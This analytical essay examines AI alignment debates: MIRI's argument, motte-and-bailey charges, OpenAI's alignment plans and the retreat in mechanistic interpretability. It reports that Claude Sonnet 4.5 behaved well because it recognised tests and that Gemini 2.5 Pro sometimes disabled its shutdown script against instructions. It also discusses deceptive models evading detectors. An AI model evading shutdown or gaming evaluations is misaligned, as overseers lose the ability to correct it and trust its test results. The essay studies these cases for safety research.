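Yudkowsky and Soares restated MIRI's case for a general audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument is mainly about what an AI would care about. Companies train modern AI systems by adjusting billions of numbers until the behaviour looks right, and nobody writes the goals. Training may then produce drives that lead to good behaviour in training but different behaviour once the AI has more options. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because it supplied energy. People later invented sweeteners that supply none.

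In this version, nobody has to write a utility function, so the difficulty of formally specifying good goals is no longer a separate premise. The complexity of value is still a reason to think that very few of the preferences an AI could end up with would be good for people. The shift is partly a response to deep learning. When Bensinger reread his 2013 essay, he was surprised that it had assumed programmers could give an advanced AI a goal they had written themselves. In MIRI's view, a worse difficulty has replaced the old one. That may be right, but readers who found the cauldron and the Outcome Pump persuasive have reason to check whether the new argument persuades them on its own.

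Critics of the current case therefore dispute how much an AI has to care about. Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* that safety depends mostly on an AI rejecting opportunities to go rogue in the situations it encounters, and that the AI need not want the same long-term future as humans. If he is right, developers have to get far less than "an entire human morality" into its preferences. Wentworth's reply to Barnett still applies, because developers would have to make the AI care about that smaller target.

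## Bold claims, modest defences and vague statements

When Bensinger told Barnett that MIRI had never considered a usable value function an important part of alignment, he was arguably defending less than MIRI's agendas had claimed. People often do this honestly, because questioning makes them notice that they said too much. Critics sometimes suspect that proponents deliberately use a bold claim to attract support, defend only a modest one when somebody objects, and go back to the bold one when the objector has left.

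### The motte and the bailey

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel, in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005), named this pattern after the motte-and-bailey, a type of medieval castle. The bailey is pleasant land protected only by a ditch, and the motte is a dank stone tower where nobody would choose to live. The defenders withdraw to the tower under heavy attack and return to the land when the attackers give up. In an argument, the bailey is a claim that people want to make but can't easily defend, and the motte is a dull claim that they can defend easily.

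One of Shackel's examples is Michel Foucault, who wrote that truth "is already power" but also defined "truth" as a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. When Shackel replaced the word with this definition throughout the passage, only mundane remarks about institutions remained. Readers can try the same substitution on any text that redefines an impressive word.

Scott Alexander popularised the idea in the Slate Star Codex post *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014). In one of his examples, people who are certain that a "singularity" is coming defend their certainty by defining the word as a time when technology becomes too different to imagine, which few people would deny. Elsewhere they use the word to mean an explosion of machine intelligence, which needs much more evidence. Alexander called this the mirror image of the weak man, because the proponent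 replaces a weak position with a strong one that is easier to defend. Two people who know both terms can therefore accuse each other indefinitely. He advised them to drop the disputed word and argue about a specific proposition.

A critic who makes this charge has to show that the proponent made a bold claim, defended a more modest one when challenged, and later returned to the bold one. Without a quotation of the bold claim, the critic may be attacking a straw man. If the modest claim wasn't a response to a challenge, the proponent may have been talking about different things at different times. Until the proponent returns to the bold claim, the retreat looks exactly like a correction. Wentworth admitted he had been overexcited about the Telephone theorem, and it would be unfair to hold that against him unless he later repeated the claim he had withdrawn.

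### When different people make the two claims

Critics can also see the pattern when nobody has changed position. *Motte/bailey doctrine is often a byproduct of distributed argumentation* describes an online discussion among twelve people, six of whom hold some version of a bold claim and six some version of a modest one. Suppose each person posts once, in random order. Of the 924 possible orders of bold and modest posts, all but seven have a modest post somewhere between two bold ones. A critic who treats the twelve as one opponent will almost certainly see a retreat to the modest claim and a return to the bold one.

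The RLHF dispute partly fit this pattern, since the method's inventors described it as a first step while companies sold products trained with it. To support the accusation, a critic would need to show that the same person or organisation had made both the bold claim and the modest one.

Shackel later qualified this defence on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics. He wrote that the motte-and-bailey is a doctrine, or body of claims, rather than a fallacy, which requires a single argument. Different people's remarks do not add up to a fallacy, but people who profess the same doctrine can still be at fault if some of them advance the bold claims under cover of others who defend the modest ones. That seems right, but membership of a field is not adherence to a doctrine. A commenter on *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* suggested asking the moderate person to tell the group publicly that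 the bold claim is false, since someone who says so only in private is benefiting from the confusion.

### Vague statements

In strategic vagueness, a proponent words one statement so loosely that supporters, funders and critics each read their own meaning into it, and never says which reading is right. There is no retreat from a bold claim to a modest one. Strategic vagueness also differs from the innocent informality of someone like Wentworth, who was waiting for the right mathematics.

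Vagueness also has legitimate uses. The communication scholar Eric Eisenberg argued in 1984 that organisations often benefit from deliberate ambiguity. A broadly worded goal lets people with different views work together without first settling every difference, which Eisenberg called "unified diversity". Ambiguity also helps organisations change direction and colleagues stay on good terms. Eisenberg recognised that it can also protect people in power, who can deny having meant whatever turns out badly.

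The benefits of a vague statement go mostly to the organisation that makes it. A funder choosing between two agendas needs to know which reading of the statement the money will fund. The funder can write down two readings that would lead to different actions and ask the proponents to choose one. If they won't choose, the statement is too vague to evaluate, though this doesn't prove that the vagueness was deliberate.

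OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) first explains its principle of "human control" vaguely, in one line saying that the company works to develop AI that "elevates humanity and promotes democratic ideals". Almost anyone could agree with that, and it does not mention control. Further down, OpenAI writes more specifically that people must be able to intervene and deactivate an AI's capabilities even if the AI can copy itself or adapt its objectives. Parts of the document are specific enough to dispute. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised its detail and strongly disagreed with several of its key assumptions.

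### Grading OpenAI's plan

In December 2022 Rob Bensinger published *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* on Yudkowsky's behalf. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with OpenAI's plan to use AI to help align AI, but they thought it very important that the company had published a plan. They challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. They argued that writing a plan forces an organisation to put its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can notice inconsistencies and later changes.

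Bensinger accepted two reasons for leaving some steps abstract. A short public document may put readers off a good but strange idea, and details may help others build more powerful AI. But he wanted something much more concrete than a promise to build AGI first and be conscientious about safety afterwards. Yudkowsky had the impression that neither Anthropic nor DeepMind had any plan, though Bensinger had not shown either company a draft and said he hoped to be wrong.

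The post also invited readers to criticise OpenAI's plan. One reader who did so listed six things that would have to happen for the plan to prevent a catastrophe, and graded how well OpenAI had covered each:

| Step | Grade |
|---|---|
| Build AI assistants that can help with alignment research | Adequate |
| Use them mainly for that, and slow other AI research when necessary | Inadequate |
| Evaluate the alignment methods they propose | Unclear |
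| Decide when it is safe to build more powerful assistants | Unaddressed |
| Use a powerful, aligned system to end the period of acute risk | Unaddressed |
| Decide what future people want, and use AI to reach it | Unaddressed |

The second step worried this critic most. An assistant good enough to speed up alignment research could also speed up the development of more powerful AI, and by the critic's count OpenAI had about 100 researchers working mainly on capabilities and 30 on alignment. Well-meaning researchers might also talk themselves into going further, arguing that if one assistant doubled the pace of alignment research, a slightly larger one would multiply it by ten. On the third step, the critic doubted that researchers could detect a deceptive system with measures such as how much people liked its answers.

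The grades describe the text fairly, but whether the gaps are faults depends on what kind of document it was. Its title called it an approach to alignment research, and it said it would not discuss questions such as whom AI should be aligned to. That puts at least part of the sixth step outside its scope. Bensinger, however, had called it OpenAI's current plan "as an organization". A commenter on the challenge asked who endorsed the plan, and guessed that only the alignment team did and that the team had no power over the rest of the company. If so, the critic was grading a research team's agenda as a company's strategy. OpenAI could have prevented this by stating whose plan it was.

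The same commenter called the document "just a meta-plan" that amounted, in the commenter's paraphrase, to admitting that nobody could solve alignment and proposing to build an AI that would make people smarter before trying again. The paraphrase is blunt but not a straw man, because OpenAI had written that it knew of no solution that would scale indefinitely and that it aimed to build a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people. It does leave out OpenAI's reason for optimism, that people would find it much easier to check such research than to produce it.

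It would be harder to accuse OpenAI of a motte-and-bailey here. It made its boldest claim, about an AI that could help "solve all other alignment problems", in the same document where it admitted that the least capable useful assistant might already be too dangerous. In the comments on Bensinger's post, someone from OpenAI's side, evidently Jan Leike, welcomed the criticism and pointed to a longer post that gave critics more to attack, instead of retreating to a more modest claim.

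### What became more definite

In 2022 OpenAI wrote that it did not know when its models would be able to contribute meaningfully to alignment research, but by September 2026 it had set dates for automating research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an automated "research intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of having one by September 2026, and repeated its goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

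OpenAI also partly addressed the step about when to build more powerful systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025), part of the non-profit's review of AI companies, notes that OpenAI's April 2025 framework commits it to pause development or deployment if its safeguards cannot adequately address the risks found in testing. In June 2026, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) called for an international organisation that could help slow frontier development when necessary. This proposal is relevant to the period of acute risk, but it depends on governments and competitors agreeing.

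Much of the plan for alignment remained general. In November 2025 the Institute found no public quantitative safety plan from OpenAI and no explicit strategy from Google DeepMind for ensuring the control or alignment of AGI. Google DeepMind had published its long paper on technical safety in April, so people evidently disagree about what counts as a strategy. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI called the idea that greater intelligence can help align superintelligence "not yet proven" and said it expected to learn more, but it did not name the results that would change its mind.

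The critic now has, if anything, more reason to worry about the second step. The 2022 document described systems that would do alignment research. The automated researcher OpenAI described in 2026 is meant to advance both deep learning and alignment, and OpenAI wrote that this system "can also be" an alignment researcher. OpenAI's capability milestones are therefore much more definite than its account of how it will keep alignment ahead of them.

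### Cognitive emulation

Conjecture, a London AI company, was openly vague about its main safety proposal. In February 2023 its co-founders Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour proposed "cognitive emulation", building AI that reasons in human-like steps so that its makers know in advance what it can and cannot do. They wanted a system good at chess for the same reasons people are. They used the word "magic" for abilities that come from black boxes nobody understands, and they wanted to use as little magic as possible and keep track of where it was.

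The central terms are ambiguous. A "human-like" system might follow steps that a person could check, or it might be no more capable than a person. Using as little magic as possible could still mean using a lot, if nothing else works. The next month, a group of readers published a list of questions in which they asked, among other things, for an example of such a system and the building blocks it would use.

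Leahy and Alfour said in the proposal itself that they were withholding technical details because other developers were racing to build the most powerful AI they could. This is close to the second of Bensinger's reasons for abstraction, and it is a respectable one. But without those details, supporters could not show that the design would work any more than critics could show that it would fail. The proposal also does not fit the motte-and-bailey pattern, because from the beginning Leahy and Alfour called it "naive" and presented it as a step towards a full solution.

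### Testing the charge

To test a charge of motte-and-bailey, a critic can record who made each claim, on what date, to which audience and in what exact words, and also what challenge, if any, came before it. The critic then looks for the same speaker returning to the bold version after defending the modest one. OpenAI's goal for March 2028 is a useful trial:

- In October 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented a research roadmap to the public. The Decoder reported the goal as a fully autonomous AI researcher that could run its own projects. Sam Altman, the chief executive, warned that the company might totally fail to reach it.
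- On 8 June 2026 Altman and Pachocki wrote on the company's website that by then AI systems "may" be doing "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research, working with its own researchers.
- On 6 September 2026 OpenAI told readers of its research blog that it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by that date. Fortune (2026) described this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision.

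This record does not support the charge, although the statements appear to move from a bold claim to a modest one and back again. Altman and Pachocki were not answering a critic in June, and just before the modest statement they had listed an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals. The modest statement was a forecast, and people can reasonably aim for more than they expect to achieve. The September version also specified human supervision, so it was milder than the one The Decoder had reported.

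The charge would be much stronger if OpenAI responded to a warning about autonomous researchers by saying it had only meant AI that works alongside its staff, and then told investors that AI would soon run its research alone.

The audience matters because speakers often drop definitions. On 29 September Altman told developers "We now have an AI research intern" (Constantin, 2026, *We now have an AI research intern*). If we replace the term with its definition, as Shackel does, this becomes a claim about well-defined tasks under human direction. That claim is less striking than the slogan but far from trivial, so the definition is not a motte in Shackel's sense.

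An accusation of motte and bailey can itself become unfalsifiable. *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* gives the hypothetical example of someone who says that a community bases all its thinking on explicit calculation. A member points to articles in which the community also recommends emotion and intuition, and the accuser dismisses them as "just the motte". No quotation can then count against the accusation, because the accuser expects moderate statements whether or not the community means them. Proponents can misuse the ambiguity too. *Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms* (2011) describes pseudoscientists who switch between versions of a theory and then accuse their critics of misrepresenting it.

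An accuser can avoid the first problem by saying beforehand what would show the accusation to be wrong, such as the person publicly disavowing the bold claim and not returning to it over the following year. It may also be better to ask which claim the person means than to accuse them of a motte-and-bailey. One commenter on the same post admitted to sliding between two versions of a belief about consciousness without noticing, and thought an accusation would only make someone in that position defensive.

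## What mechanistic interpretability was meant to achieve

Some leading researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks' internal computations, have openly scaled back their aims. In 2022 Neel Nanda, a founding figure of the field, listed twenty ways it might make AI safer. In December 2025 his team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped trying to understand whole networks.

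### The ambitious aim and the modest one

A neural network produces its output by simple arithmetic on billions of stored numbers, called parameters. Researchers can read every parameter and every intermediate result, or activation, but mostly don't know what these numbers mean. The ambitious aim of mechanistic interpretability is to find out. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, defines this aim as specifying a network's computation completely, possibly as explicitly as pseudocode (an informal outline of a computer program) would.

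Complete understanding is attractive because an AI with a hidden dangerous goal might behave well in every test. An account of what the network computes could show that it has no such goal, but only if the account were nearly complete. As the interviewer Robert Wiblin suggested to Nanda in July 2025, if researchers understood 90% of a model, the deception could be in the other 10%.

The modest aim is to build tools that help with particular safety problems, such as detecting misuse or finding out why a model did something strange. Such a tool can work even if its makers understand very little of the model, but it can't show that the model has no hidden goal. The argument that nobody will ever fully understand a large network is therefore an objection only to the ambitious aim. If simpler methods detect misuse equally well, that mainly weakens the case for the modest aim.

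Much of the dispute concerns a method called the sparse autoencoder. Networks seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so most single neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated things, which researchers call superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that takes the activations at one point in the model, a list of numbers x, and rewrites them as a sum of patterns from a long dictionary:

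x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

Each pattern d is a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature on the current input. Training rewards a close match to x and penalises using many features at once, so most of the strengths are zero. Researchers then look at what switches each feature on. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reported in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company had found over 30 million features in one version of its model Claude. When Anthropic artificially strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts, in which case 30 million is about 3%. His colleague Chris Olah, in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), had described resolving superposition as the foundation for the field's larger ambitions, so those ambitions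 depended heavily on whether this method worked.

### Twenty theories of impact

*A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022) lists 20 arguments for the agenda that Nanda, then at Anthropic, had heard. Several involve inspecting a model for signs of misalignment, either during training or before release. Others are about institutions. Regulators could write better rules if such inspections existed, and rival developers could trust each other more if they could examine each other's systems. Another is "microscope AI", in which people would train a model, study what it had learned and use that knowledge without deploying the model. A small discussion group rated the theories and gave the top rating to the idea that interpretability would speed up other alignment research by showing why models go wrong.

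Nanda wrote the post in one to three hours and warned that some of the theories overlapped. He later said its main point was that interpretability could help in many ways, and that having several in mind was better than working backwards from one "specific and fragile theory of change".

This is sensible advice for a researcher, but it makes an agenda hard to criticise. Nanda gave no probabilities, so let each of the twenty theories have a 5% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that at least one works is

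1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

A critic who completely refutes ten of them lowers this only to 40%, and has to refute eighteen to bring it below 10%.

The result depends heavily on independence. Suppose that all twenty theories need the same assumption, which is true with probability s, and that each theory still has a 5% chance overall. If the assumption is true, each theory works with probability 0.05/s, and the chance of at least one success is

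s × [1 − (1 − 0.05/s)²⁰].

| Probability of the shared assumption | Chance that each theory works if it is true | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 64% |
| 50% | 10% | 44% |
| 20% | 25% | 20% |
| 10% | 50% | 10% |
| 5% | 100% | 5% |

In the lower rows, twenty theories together are worth hardly more than the one assumption they all depend on, so a critic who halves the probability of that assumption also halves the total.

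On a rough count, at least eight of Nanda's theories of impact, including those about inspection, industry norms and regulation, need a tool for determining whether a model is misaligned. If nobody can build one, they all fail. A few theories need much less. One is that a field used to understanding its models would notice more clearly how little it understood. In another, Nanda asks whether a theory of impact is needed at all, since understanding a black box is bound to help. No experiment on a network could count against that last claim.

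### Segerie's critique and the replies

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (August 2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie rejected most of Nanda's list. His most general objection was that whatever one wants to do with interpretability, one can probably do better without it. For example, he expected that if DeepMind ever discovered a model deceiving people, it would most likely do so through ordinary prompting. He also argued that researchers had used interpretability to explain surprises but not to predict them. They had first noticed through behavioural tests that models suddenly learn to copy sequences, and then found the mechanism responsible.

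Segerie thought one of the main forms of the ambitious aim, listing every feature in a model and checking for dangerous ones, was hopeless. A feature that responds to pictures of guns might belong to a dangerous system or to one that is good at recognising guns. There might also be no deceptive thought to find. He quoted the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who had compared a deceptive model to a factory cleaning robot that has no plan for what it would do in a jungle. A model that has never had a chance to seize power might have no plan to do so, yet still do it if the chance came.

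Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* attracted complaints about misrepresentation, which he had partly invited. The post opens with a warning that some of the ideas it criticises "are not supported by anyone" and are there to explain the difficulties. He noted that nobody had ever claimed one of these, the idea that solving interpretability would end the danger from AI, but readers are left unsure which of the other positions he criticises have real defenders.

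A commenter, evidently the researcher Richard Ngo, accused Segerie of attacking "weird strawmen", citing his remark that he did not understand how looking at random bits of a model would help with deception. That example was not a straw man, because Segerie was quoting Nanda, who had written that auditing for deception was plausibly possible "with just the ability to look at random bits of the model". At most it was a weak man, a real but weak version of the argument, since Nanda had called his own thoughts scattered and early. Hubinger complained with better reason that Segerie had quoted him on how hard it would be to detect deception with interpretability but had left out his view that the alternatives were even harder.

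Ngo's main reply, which did not depend on Nanda's list, was that Segerie's whole method was wrong for new science, because nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what electricity was. He thought interpretability was the best route to a principled understanding of deep learning, and that this was reason enough to pursue it. Segerie answered that this argument "proves too much". Ngo then proposed looking for deep problems with fascinating phenomena and rapid feedback from reality, a test that would rule out some research.

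If Ngo was right, a critic could refute all twenty theories without refuting the agenda. A later defence, *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, also mentions "many alternative routes to impact" beyond those it argues for. Science has often produced unlisted benefits, so they are a fair reason to fund some basic research, but they don't establish how much a funder should spend on this field instead of another. Ngo himself thought that too many junior researchers had probably chosen it. Someone else accused Ngo of a motte-and-bailey but did not quote him making the bolder claim, so the charge fails the test described in the previous section.

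Two other replies were more specific about what success would look like. Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the ambitious version would need to explain about 90% of what training had put into almost any randomly chosen part of a model. He thought such explanations could be at most about 1,000 times shorter than the model, so explaining a model with a trillion parameters would take at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. He considered the field very far from this. Rohin Shah, by then at Google DeepMind, described the company's interpretability work as a bet on creating new abilities that other alignment methods could use. He was also keen to try interpretability on practical tasks, because researchers who don't really understand a model will fail at them.

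Segerie later graded his own claims. He still thought reverse-engineering had made little progress, but said he had been too confident that nobody could list a model's features, because sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected. He judged that he had been wrong to say useful interpretability would be too dangerous to publish. He was unsure about his most general objection, that other methods would do better, though he could not name a realistic task on which mechanistic interpretability had beaten them.

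### The sparse autoencoder results

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested that objection directly. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported an attempt to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Their baseline was a linear probe, one of the simplest detectors, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and flags the prompt if the total is high enough. They compared it with detectors built from a small number of sparse autoencoder features, and tested both on jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) that were not in the training examples.

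The team had expected the sparse autoencoders to do better than the linear probes. A detector that uses a few readable features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training examples, and so work better on unfamiliar tricks. But the linear probes were nearly perfect, and the sparse autoencoders did worse. In response, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority "for the moment".

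Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found much the same in a wider set of tests. Sparse autoencoders looked promising for spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods did about as well. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the same researchers wrote that promising results had "initially tricked" them, and that the advantage disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a strong baseline. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both projects, so the two results are not fully independent. But the researchers had invested heavily in the method and wanted it to work, which makes their negative findings more credible.

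*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at a major machine-learning conference in 2026, suggests one reason for the disappointment. Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so the researchers made artificial data from features they had chosen. Three of the four leading designs they tested recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. A sparse autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations fairly well and still fail to recover most of the true features. DeepMind's team had spent the first half of 2024 trying to make its autoencoders reproduce activations more accurately.

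These results are evidence against sparse autoencoders, mostly on tasks where researchers already know what they are looking for. They don't show that networks are impossible to understand. Sparse autoencoders have helped researchers discover things they had not thought to look for, such as that a language model internally represents whether it can recall facts about a given person or place.

### A target for 2027 and a call to spend less

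A month after DeepMind's negative results, Amodei published a much more hopeful assessment. He set a goal for Anthropic that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems." He also bet strongly that within 5 to 10 years interpretability would work like an MRI scan, as a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI. He worried this might be too late, because he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

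Amodei's optimism rested mainly on newer work that traced how features combine. When someone asks Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which helps to activate one for Austin. He also described an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others tried to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Amodei asked "So what?" of a complete list of features, and acknowledged that there was still a gap between theory and practical value.

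In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the field should get fewer resources. They reviewed a decade of methods that had caused excitement and then disappointed, including a 2015 method for showing what individual neurons respond to, and called the returns "roughly nonexistent". They recommended an approach Hendrycks had worked on himself, which starts with patterns across many neurons, as meteorologists study weather without following every molecule.

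Their essay has two versions, which describe DeepMind's decision differently. According to the newsletter version, DeepMind was giving less priority to mechanistic interpretability as a whole. The version on AI Frontiers' website matches what Smith and colleagues had announced, which was that DeepMind's researchers were giving less priority to sparse autoencoders. A reader of the newsletter would have thought that DeepMind had turned against the agenda seven months before its team announced any change of aim.

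Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubted that anyone could reduce a model of several terabytes to an explanation of about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. That is a reduction by a factor of more than a billion, whereas Greenblatt's standard had allowed for a factor of 1,000 at most. Their argument about length therefore doesn't apply to the version he described, but their point about rare cases still does. A short explanation leaves out the exceptions, and dangerous behaviour may be among them, so an explanation that is mostly right cannot achieve the ambitious aim.

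### DeepMind's change of direction

Nanda had been changing his mind for some time before the announcement. Summarising their July interview, Wiblin described him as moving from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". In December, Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). They were disappointed by progress towards complete reverse-engineering, and proposed starting from a problem that matters for advanced AI, finding a proxy task on today's models, and trying the simplest methods first.

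Their main example was Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers recorded the model's activations on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user. When they reran the tests with the difference subtracted from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this subtraction. In a talk that month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that all the work aimed at near-complete understanding had been useless in this case.

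The 8% figure needs some care because the subtracted pattern might itself contain something related to misbehaviour, and so cause what it appeared to reveal. Nanda and colleagues raised this possibility but did not think it explained the result.

In another example, DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning, without measuring its internals, and found that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. Once they told it that shutdown took priority over the maths, it always complied. This is close to what Segerie had predicted in 2023, although the model was not deceiving anyone.

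### Whether it was a retreat

Several things suggest that this change was an honest correction, although giving up a bold aim after failures can also be a way of protecting an agenda. The people who announced the change had held the old aim themselves. They named it, said they had abandoned it, and described their 2024 research as containing "significant tactical errors". They acknowledged that, in a strictly technical sense, they were giving up. They did not claim to have meant the modest version all along, though they could have found support for that in Nanda's list, where speeding up other alignment research was the top-rated theory. They also had evidence from their own experiments, and they credited Shah and others with reaching many of the same conclusions earlier.

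They gave up the hope of certifying that a model contains no hidden goal, and the belief that looking inside a model is inherently more rigorous than studying its behaviour. They did not say that others should stop pursuing ambitious reverse-engineering, which they still counted as one bet among several.

The new agenda as a whole is harder to test than its individual projects. Each project has a task and, if it is exploratory, a suggested limit of about two weeks before the researchers check its progress. But the final goal is for the arrival of highly capable AI to go well, and the team named no result that would show that pragmatic interpretability is a poor way to pursue it. The team also widened its scope to any work that uses a model's internals or explains its behaviour. Both the Sonnet and the Gemini cases count as successes under that definition but not under the older one, because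 Anthropic used Sonnet's internals to control the model without explaining it, and the Gemini study did not look inside the model. Nanda and colleagues said plainly that their proposal was broader than mechanistic interpretability, and anyone who cites these cases in reply to Hendrycks and Hiscott should say so too.

*Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), an entry in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's catalogue, estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people work full-time in this way. It names Amodei among them, although he had written that he wanted a scan that "would fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model".

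### The case for each aim

One argument for pragmatic work is that it helps researchers avoid deceiving themselves. If they only try to improve a score for reproducing activations, they can spend months on it without learning whether the score matters. DeepMind's team learned more from a practical task with a strong baseline. Researchers can also test more of the important questions now that models are more capable. For example, they could not study how to stop a model from recognising tests until models began to do it. And if companies will deploy powerful AI within a few years, a partial tool that is ready by then is more useful than a complete theory that comes later.

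One objection from 2026 is that researchers who take this approach do the extra work of studying a model's internals, but others judge them against easier methods that don't require it. On this view, the projects that survive will be those that improved a measured result, whether or not they taught anyone how the model works. For example, researchers can train one language model to describe another's activations in words. The descriptions may be useful, but nobody can trace which part of an activation produced which part of the description, and the describing model may describe thoughts that are not there.

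DeepMind's team had partly anticipated this objection by arguing that a task can itself test understanding. In one exercise, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked colleagues who did not know the goal to find it. But the colleagues' data included some obviously suspicious training documents, so some of their solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. A task that appears to require understanding may have a shortcut its designers missed. The objection therefore has some force as an argument for choosing tasks more carefully and for funding some research that doesn't have to beat a baseline, but it gives no reason to think the ambitious aim is achievable.

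Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended that aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a few days after DeepMind's announcement. He compared pragmatic methods to fixing broken software by changing settings until it works, without knowing when the fix will fail. Understanding the program may give some warning. He argued that deep understanding would also help most where different explanations predict the same behaviour, as they do when a model may be scheming. A commenter who agreed added that training against a partial detector teaches a model to evade it, and that a full explanation might show how to correct the underlying fault.

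Gao pointed to measurable progress. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour of a small language model with a circuit of over two dozen attention heads, or more than 1,500 channels at 64 per head. By 2025 his team could explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledged that the comparison is uneven, because his team had trained new models designed to be easy to interpret. He also wrote that every existing technique scored exactly zero on the strongest tests of an explanation that researchers could think of. His intended milestone was a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, and he allowed that full understanding might be impossible.

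One reader asked what "full understanding" meant. If it meant holding all the detail of a large model in mind, no person could do it. If it meant being able to answer any single question given enough time, the answer would still depend on no relevant structure being hidden elsewhere in the model. If it meant only giving more reliable answers than simpler methods do, he saw no reason to call it ambitious. He still liked most of the research and thought that he and Gao might largely agree about what to do next. Gao conceded in his post that he had no watertight definition, but argued that AI companies had made rapid progress without one for general intelligence. That is a fair defence of the research, but only the strictest of the three readings would let anyone rule out a hidden goal.

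Ngo objected to DeepMind's announcement much as he had objected to Segerie. He thought asking for a theory of change, or for results within ten years, steers people away from the most important discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin could not have met such a demand. DeepMind's team accepted that some researchers should work from curiosity alone, but thought too many already did.

### Safety assessments and the 2027 target

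The interpretability research used in assessments of released models fits the modest aim. The audit of Sonnet 4.5 is the clearest case, because it changed the result of a test that had stopped working. Anthropic's interpretability researchers also took part in the audit of Claude Opus 4.5. For Gemini 3 Pro, DeepMind's team read transcripts from the model's training, found some awareness of being tested, and contributed this finding to the safety report. None of this work established that a model had no hidden goal, and simple methods contributed the most.

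As of December 2026, Amodei's target is almost due. "By 2027" could mean by the start of the year, which is weeks away, or by its end. The target is a claim about a rate, so checking it would require a broad set of models with known problems, and a count of how many problems interpretability tools detect and how often they raise a false alarm. The Sonnet audit was a single case, so it can't establish a rate. The exercise with the planted flaw comes closer because the organisers knew the right answer, but it involved one flaw, and only some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability tools.

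These results fall far short of showing that Anthropic has met the target, though they don't show that it will miss it. Amodei did not define "reliably", "most" or "model problems", so a company that detected most faults in one narrow class could announce success while its critics pointed to all the faults outside that class. The deadline for his larger bet, on something like an MRI scan for AI, falls between 2030 and 2035.

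## Stating in advance what would count as failure

Amodei's target for 2027 has a date, but he and his critics could still disagree about whether Anthropic has met it. They would have less to argue about if he had named a failure condition, an observation on which an agenda's proponents would abandon or substantially revise the agenda. A usable failure condition meets four requirements:

- Supporters and critics can both tell whether it has happened.
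- It has a date, so that nobody can wait for ever.
- It bears on the agenda's core claim, and not just on an auxiliary assumption that proponents could replace.
- The proponents accept it before anyone knows the result.

Some failure conditions test the core claim more strongly than others. Ambitious targets may motivate researchers, but they make poor failure conditions because a group could easily miss them even if its core claim were true. Suppose a group would always miss its target if the claim were false. If it would also miss 90% of the time if the claim were true, a miss multiplies the odds on the claim by only 0.9. With a less ambitious target that it would miss only 20% of the time if the claim were true, a miss multiplies the odds by 0.2.

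Proponents also need to say whether the theory, the method or the plan would have failed. A theory fails if its claims about AI systems are false. A method fails if it doesn't work, or works less well than a simpler one. A plan can fail even when the theory and the method are sound, because the money runs out or the people leave.

### OpenAI's four-year goal

In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike announced a team that would try to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". They promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The team would build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use vast amounts of computing power to align more capable systems.

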